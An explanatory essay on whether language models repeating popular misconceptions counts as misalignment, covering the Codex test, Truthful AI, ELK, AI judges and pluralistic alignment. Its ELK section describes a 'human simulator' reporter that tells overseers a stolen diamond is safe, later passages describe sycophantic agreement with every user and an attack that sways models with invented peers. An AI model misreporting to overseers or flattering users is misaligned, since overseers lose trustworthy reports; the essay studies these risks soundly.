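| Spectrum Tuning | Represent opinion on new tasks | Matched or beat base models in 20 of 21 comparisons (Sorensen and colleagues) | Weaker than ordinary assistants on standard tests |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | More variety among good answers | 74.6% more different words (Lanchantin and colleagues) | 6.4% lower quality; ignores how common each view is |
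| Inverse probability scaling | Shares proportional to rewards | Closer to the target on grid tasks (Sinha and colleagues) | Equal rewards erase real differences in popularity |
| Separate entropy weight | Represent raters' preferences | Better trade-off than ordinary temperature (Slocum and colleagues) | Quality falls before representation becomes proportional |
| Verbalized sampling | Represent opinion or add variety, without training | 1.6–2.1 times the variety in creative writing (Zhang and colleagues) | A plain request for all answers may work as well |
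| Selecting and weighting text | Truth | Mostly indirect, such as Gopher's results | Can remove rare material; keeps experts' shared mistakes |
| Training on corrections | Truth | Truthfulness rose from 39% to 74% on one test | Small gain on a second test; depends on the corrector |
| Reward for checkable answers | Truth | First-attempt score rose from 20.9% to 24.8% (Li and colleagues) | Needs a reliable check; can eliminate other correct solutions |

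## Whether conformity is an alignment problem

In AI research, *alignment* means getting a system to do what its developers and users intend. Researchers usually count an error as an alignment failure only if the system could have done better. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 for 1241 × 123, it output 14,812 instead of 152,643. GPT-3 had not learned multiplication well enough from its training text, so learning the text better would help. But learning the text better would not stop GPT-3 from repeating that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, because people often write that.

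*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, proposes a test to distinguish these cases. A model is misaligned if the user would prefer a different output and the model can both produce that output and tell when the user wants it. An ability counts even if it takes a better prompt or a little fine-tuning to bring it out.

Codex failed this test. Researchers gave it 158 programming problems, preceded either by three examples of correct code or by three with subtle bugs. It wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. Codex could write better programs, but it had been trained to predict how files continue, and a file that begins with bugs probably continues with them.

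By this test, the same false answer can reflect a lack of ability in a small model and misalignment in a large one. A small model that attributes ulcers to stress may never have learned that a bacterium can cause them. A large one may name the bacterium when the prompt resembles a medical textbook but still answer "stress" when a user asks casually.

The argument that conformity is an alignment problem has five premises:

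1. Users want true answers to questions of fact and fairly balanced answers on matters of opinion.
2. Training rewards a model for predicting what people write.
3. What people write differs from what users want when most of the relevant text is wrong or one-sided.
4. Making the model more capable doesn't close this gap by itself.
5. So many people use the same models that the errors become common to many of them.

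None of these premises requires conformist transmission, because a model that only matches frequencies still repeats a misconception as often as people write it.

### Do users want the truth?

Whether a base model that repeats common misconceptions is aligned depends on how it is used. Most people who ask what causes ulcers want the correct answer, but a novelist may want a character to get it wrong, and a sociologist simulating a survey needs the wrong answer to appear as often as real people believe it. A model that attributes ulcers to stress 70% of the time could suit the sociologist but mislead a patient.

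People also don't always reward what they want. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) describe a company that uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write headlines that get more clicks. Nobody at the company intends to deceive readers, and the model may have little understanding of what makes a headline false, but training reinforces any falsehood that attracts clicks.

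Evans and colleagues propose judging AI systems by *truthfulness* (whether their statements are true) and not only by *honesty* (whether the statements match what the system believes). A model that had absorbed the myth about ulcers could repeat it honestly. Since no system can avoid every error, they suggest requiring systems to avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that AI systems of the time could have recognised as such. A model that had learned the medical literature would be negligent if it blamed stress for ulcers, but not if it repeated a mistake that nobody had yet found reason to doubt. Like the Codex test, this standard excuses errors the system could not have avoided.

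### Does training reward what people write?

Better imitation of human text makes a base model more conformist, as the mathematics of the loss function shows. Evans and colleagues think GPT-3 probably repeats common falsehoods because it is good at its training objective. They class this as a failure of *outer alignment*, in which the objective differs from what the developers want. In a failure of *inner alignment*, the objective is right but the model learns a different one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, also calls the objective of predicting web text "misaligned", because it differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

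But the same objective rewards a model for predicting experts, and GPT-3 became more truthful when its prompt described a careful professor. By the Codex test, this strengthens the case for misalignment, because GPT-3 could give some true answers that it did not give without that prompt. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) discusses the same result but also points to clear gaps in the models' factual knowledge, so a lack of ability explains some of the errors.

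### How often is the majority wrong?

On most factual questions the common answer is true, so rewarding it does no harm, but imitation can still mislead. When Evans and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the closest supermarket, its answer was the corner of Main Street and Elm Street, which may be right for some Americans but was wrong in Oxford, where they were. People also write "I don't know" based on what they know themselves, so imitating them doesn't train a model to indicate when it lacks the answer.

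The consensus is usually right, so a model that sometimes rejects it could easily do more harm than good. Suppose that a few people dispute the consensus on each of 1,000 questions, and that the consensus is wrong on 50 of them. A model that always follows the consensus makes 50 errors. A second model rejects it on 40 of those 50 questions, but also on 10% of the other 950. That model makes 105 errors, 95 of them by rejecting a correct consensus. To make fewer errors than the first model, it would have to reject a correct consensus less than about 4% of the time.

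This is a good reason not to train models to be contrarian. It is a weaker objection to training on checked answers, because that corrects particular errors and leaves the rest of the consensus alone. Evans and colleagues would also encourage AI systems to propose alternative theories, provided they remain truthful. A model can explain an unpopular theory and say that it is probably wrong.

### Does more capability close the gap?

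Evans and colleagues argued that scaling up GPT-3 would fix its arithmetic but not its misconceptions, because a larger model would only get better at imitating human text. They called this speculative. The TruthfulQA results for models of the time were mostly consistent with it. Later models that did better usually had post-training or better training text as well as greater size.

One could object that conformity is an ordinary quality defect, not an alignment problem, if post-training repairs it. This is partly a dispute about words. Developers had to change the training objective to make the repair, as one would expect if the objective was at fault. The objection is stronger as a claim about how serious the problem is. A small amount of fine-tuning made Alpaca much more truthful on one set of misconceptions, and developers can correct any popular error they know about.

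Raters can't train a model out of errors they don't recognise. Evans and colleagues compare people supervising a far more knowledgeable AI to a hunter-gatherer evaluating the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. Post-training can stop a model from repeating the general public's mistakes while still rewarding it for agreeing with its raters' mistakes.

### Raters who share the mistake

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how this could happen. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show. Another part, the *reporter*, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter by supplying the answers in cases they can judge for themselves.

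Training could produce two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into words. A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief makes the camera show a diamond that is no longer there, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Suppose people label 1,000 training cases and get 20 wrong. The human simulator's answers match all 1,000 labels and the direct translator's match only 980, so training favours the human simulator. If people make no mistakes, both reporters match every label, so the labels give no reason to prefer the direct translator. Asking the model whether it is being honest doesn't help either. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* includes a dialogue in which a model of this kind answers yes, because that is what the questioner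 is likely to believe.

A human simulator trained by raters who blame stress for ulcers would also blame stress, even if it had learned the medical literature. Copying the raters' beliefs exactly would be enough to produce this error, without exaggerating them.

The vault is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often real training produces a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that a reporter trained on easy cases would also be honest about hard ones, but they wanted a method that could not fail. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals for such a method, 32 of which won prizes. Most proposals explored approaches the centre had already considered.

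### Judges that share the mistake

Using language models as judges could help if the judges make different mistakes from the models they assess. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far this is true. For questions with two options, their measure, if it uses only the chosen answers, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

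The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. If a judge and a model are each right 90% of the time, they would both be right by chance on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for an expected agreement of 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, the measure is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. They are then both wrong on 5.5% of questions, so the judge shares 55% of the model's errors instead of 10%, and is unlikely to notice them.

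Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to exam questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. Accuracy explained part of this, but the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65 after they controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

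Similarity between models also mattered in training. When Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, the larger models improved by an average of 7.4 percentage points and became more accurate than the smaller ones. They gained less on tasks where the two had made similar mistakes before training, since the smaller model's labels would repeat those mistakes instead of correcting them.

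Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This threatens a proposal by Evans and colleagues to combine AI judges from different developers so that their individual biases cancel out. But the errors that models share aren't necessarily popular among people, and Goel and colleagues did not establish why the models had become more alike. Their evidence is correlational, comes from multiple-choice questions, and covers no model newer than early 2025.

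### What widespread use adds

If a popular misconception is as common in the training text as among people, a model that matches the text's frequencies will repeat it at the same rate. Users who each adopt a separate answer from that model will then hold the misconception as often as before. The last premise therefore depends on models repeating the misconception more often than the text does, or on people losing other sources that would have corrected them.

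In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) argues that the loss of variety should be a central concern of AI safety. Rare cases can be unusually informative, like outliers in science, and some have very large effects, as when an unusual road situation causes an accident. The experiences of minorities are also found in uncommon text. Rios-Sialer also lists existential risks, including a gradual loss of human influence over culture, and compares language models with social networks, whose harms have sometimes escalated into violence.

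In the paper's experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse and usually made the nurse a woman in a heterosexual relationship. Most nurses are women, so a model that matched frequencies might do the same. But in some stories the model made the nurse a woman even though the opening mentioned the nurse "and his partner", which is harder to explain as accurate prediction. Neither result is much evidence about existential risk, and the paper's argument on that subject relies on analogy and on other people's theories.

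Some loss of variety is also deliberate. Developers want a model to refuse every time it is asked to help with a poisoning, even if human answers would vary. Rios-Sialer recognises this aim but argues that post-training also reduces variety in much else as a side effect.

Conformity within a conversation may be a more direct safety risk, because someone could exploit it. De Marzo and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make a single model adopt a position it would otherwise reject by inventing a list of peers who hold that position. In some of their simulated groups, fewer than one adversarial agent for every ten ordinary ones was enough to change the group's position. This risk would remain even if models' answers to ordinary questions were perfectly truthful, because it comes from how models respond to the prompt.

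### Values and majorities

A majority can be wrong about ulcers in a way that it can't be wrong about milk in tea. An aligned assistant needs some way to deal with disagreement on questions like the one about tea, and on more serious ones such as assisted dying. Suppose ten users, seven of whom hold the majority view, rate three possible replies to a question about assisted dying from 0 to 10.

| Reply | Rating from each of the seven | Rating from each of the three | Average | Lowest |
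|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the majority's case | 6 | 1 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Mostly the minority's case | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Both cases equally | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first reply would win a vote, the second has the highest average rating, and the third is best for the least satisfied user. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, warn that majority rule risks a tyranny of the majority and that averaging can give too much influence to fanatics, whose ratings are extreme.

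*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that people often call training on average preferences democratic, although it smooths over legitimate differences. Preference optimisation usually works more like a vote than an average, because raters say which of two replies they prefer but not how strongly. If 70% prefer the first reply to the third, training with a weak KL penalty can exaggerate that majority until the other 30% almost never see the balanced reply. The paper adds that developers could combine ratings in ways that preserve disagreement, but that commercial products favour a single consistent answer.

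Sorensen and colleagues describe three alternatives, which they call forms of *pluralism*:

- An *Overton* pluralistic model sets out all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- A *steerable* model answers from whatever perspective the user requests, such as that of a particular religion or school of philosophy.
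- A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. This is frequency matching with people, not text, as the source.

Setting out every answer can create a false balance between strong and weak positions. Steering a model towards a group's views can reduce that group to a stereotype. Matching a population's opinions reproduces the harmful ones in proportion, and someone has to choose the population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore separates how a model should handle disagreement from whose judgements define success. Those judgements might come from a whole population, a country or a smaller group. For example, an assistant could match national opinion on assisted dying but badly misrepresent opinion in one region.

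A model can also match the split of opinion in a population without exposing anyone to disagreement. If 70% of users support assisted dying, 30% oppose it, and the model tells each of them they are right, its answers will split 70 to 30, just as the public does. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that training on human preferences encourages such agreement, so pluralism can fail in individual conversations even if it succeeds across the population.

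Moral change is another difficulty, because views that most people now accept often began with a small minority. An assistant trained on the writing of 1800 would probably have treated votes for women as eccentric. If 2% of people hold a new moral view, a frequency-matching model expresses it in one answer out of 50. A model with an exponent of 2, which weights each view by the square of its frequency, expresses it in about one out of 2,400.

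Overton pluralism doesn't fully solve this. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A moral view held by 2% of people may meet neither condition. Their definition of a correct answer has a similar weakness. It includes any answer that the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with, so a misconception shared by nearly everybody would count as correct.

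Evans and colleagues worry that badly chosen standards of truth for AI could cause human beliefs to become rigid, and they recommend that the bodies judging truth not rely too heavily on precedent. Feedback between language models and their users could have the same effect, as the lock-in models suggest. But most unpopular moral views don't turn out to be improvements, and a language model can't look up which ones will. A steerable model could still present the best case for an unpopular view to anyone who asks, without promoting it to everyone else. That doesn't help people who have never heard of the view and so don't know to ask.
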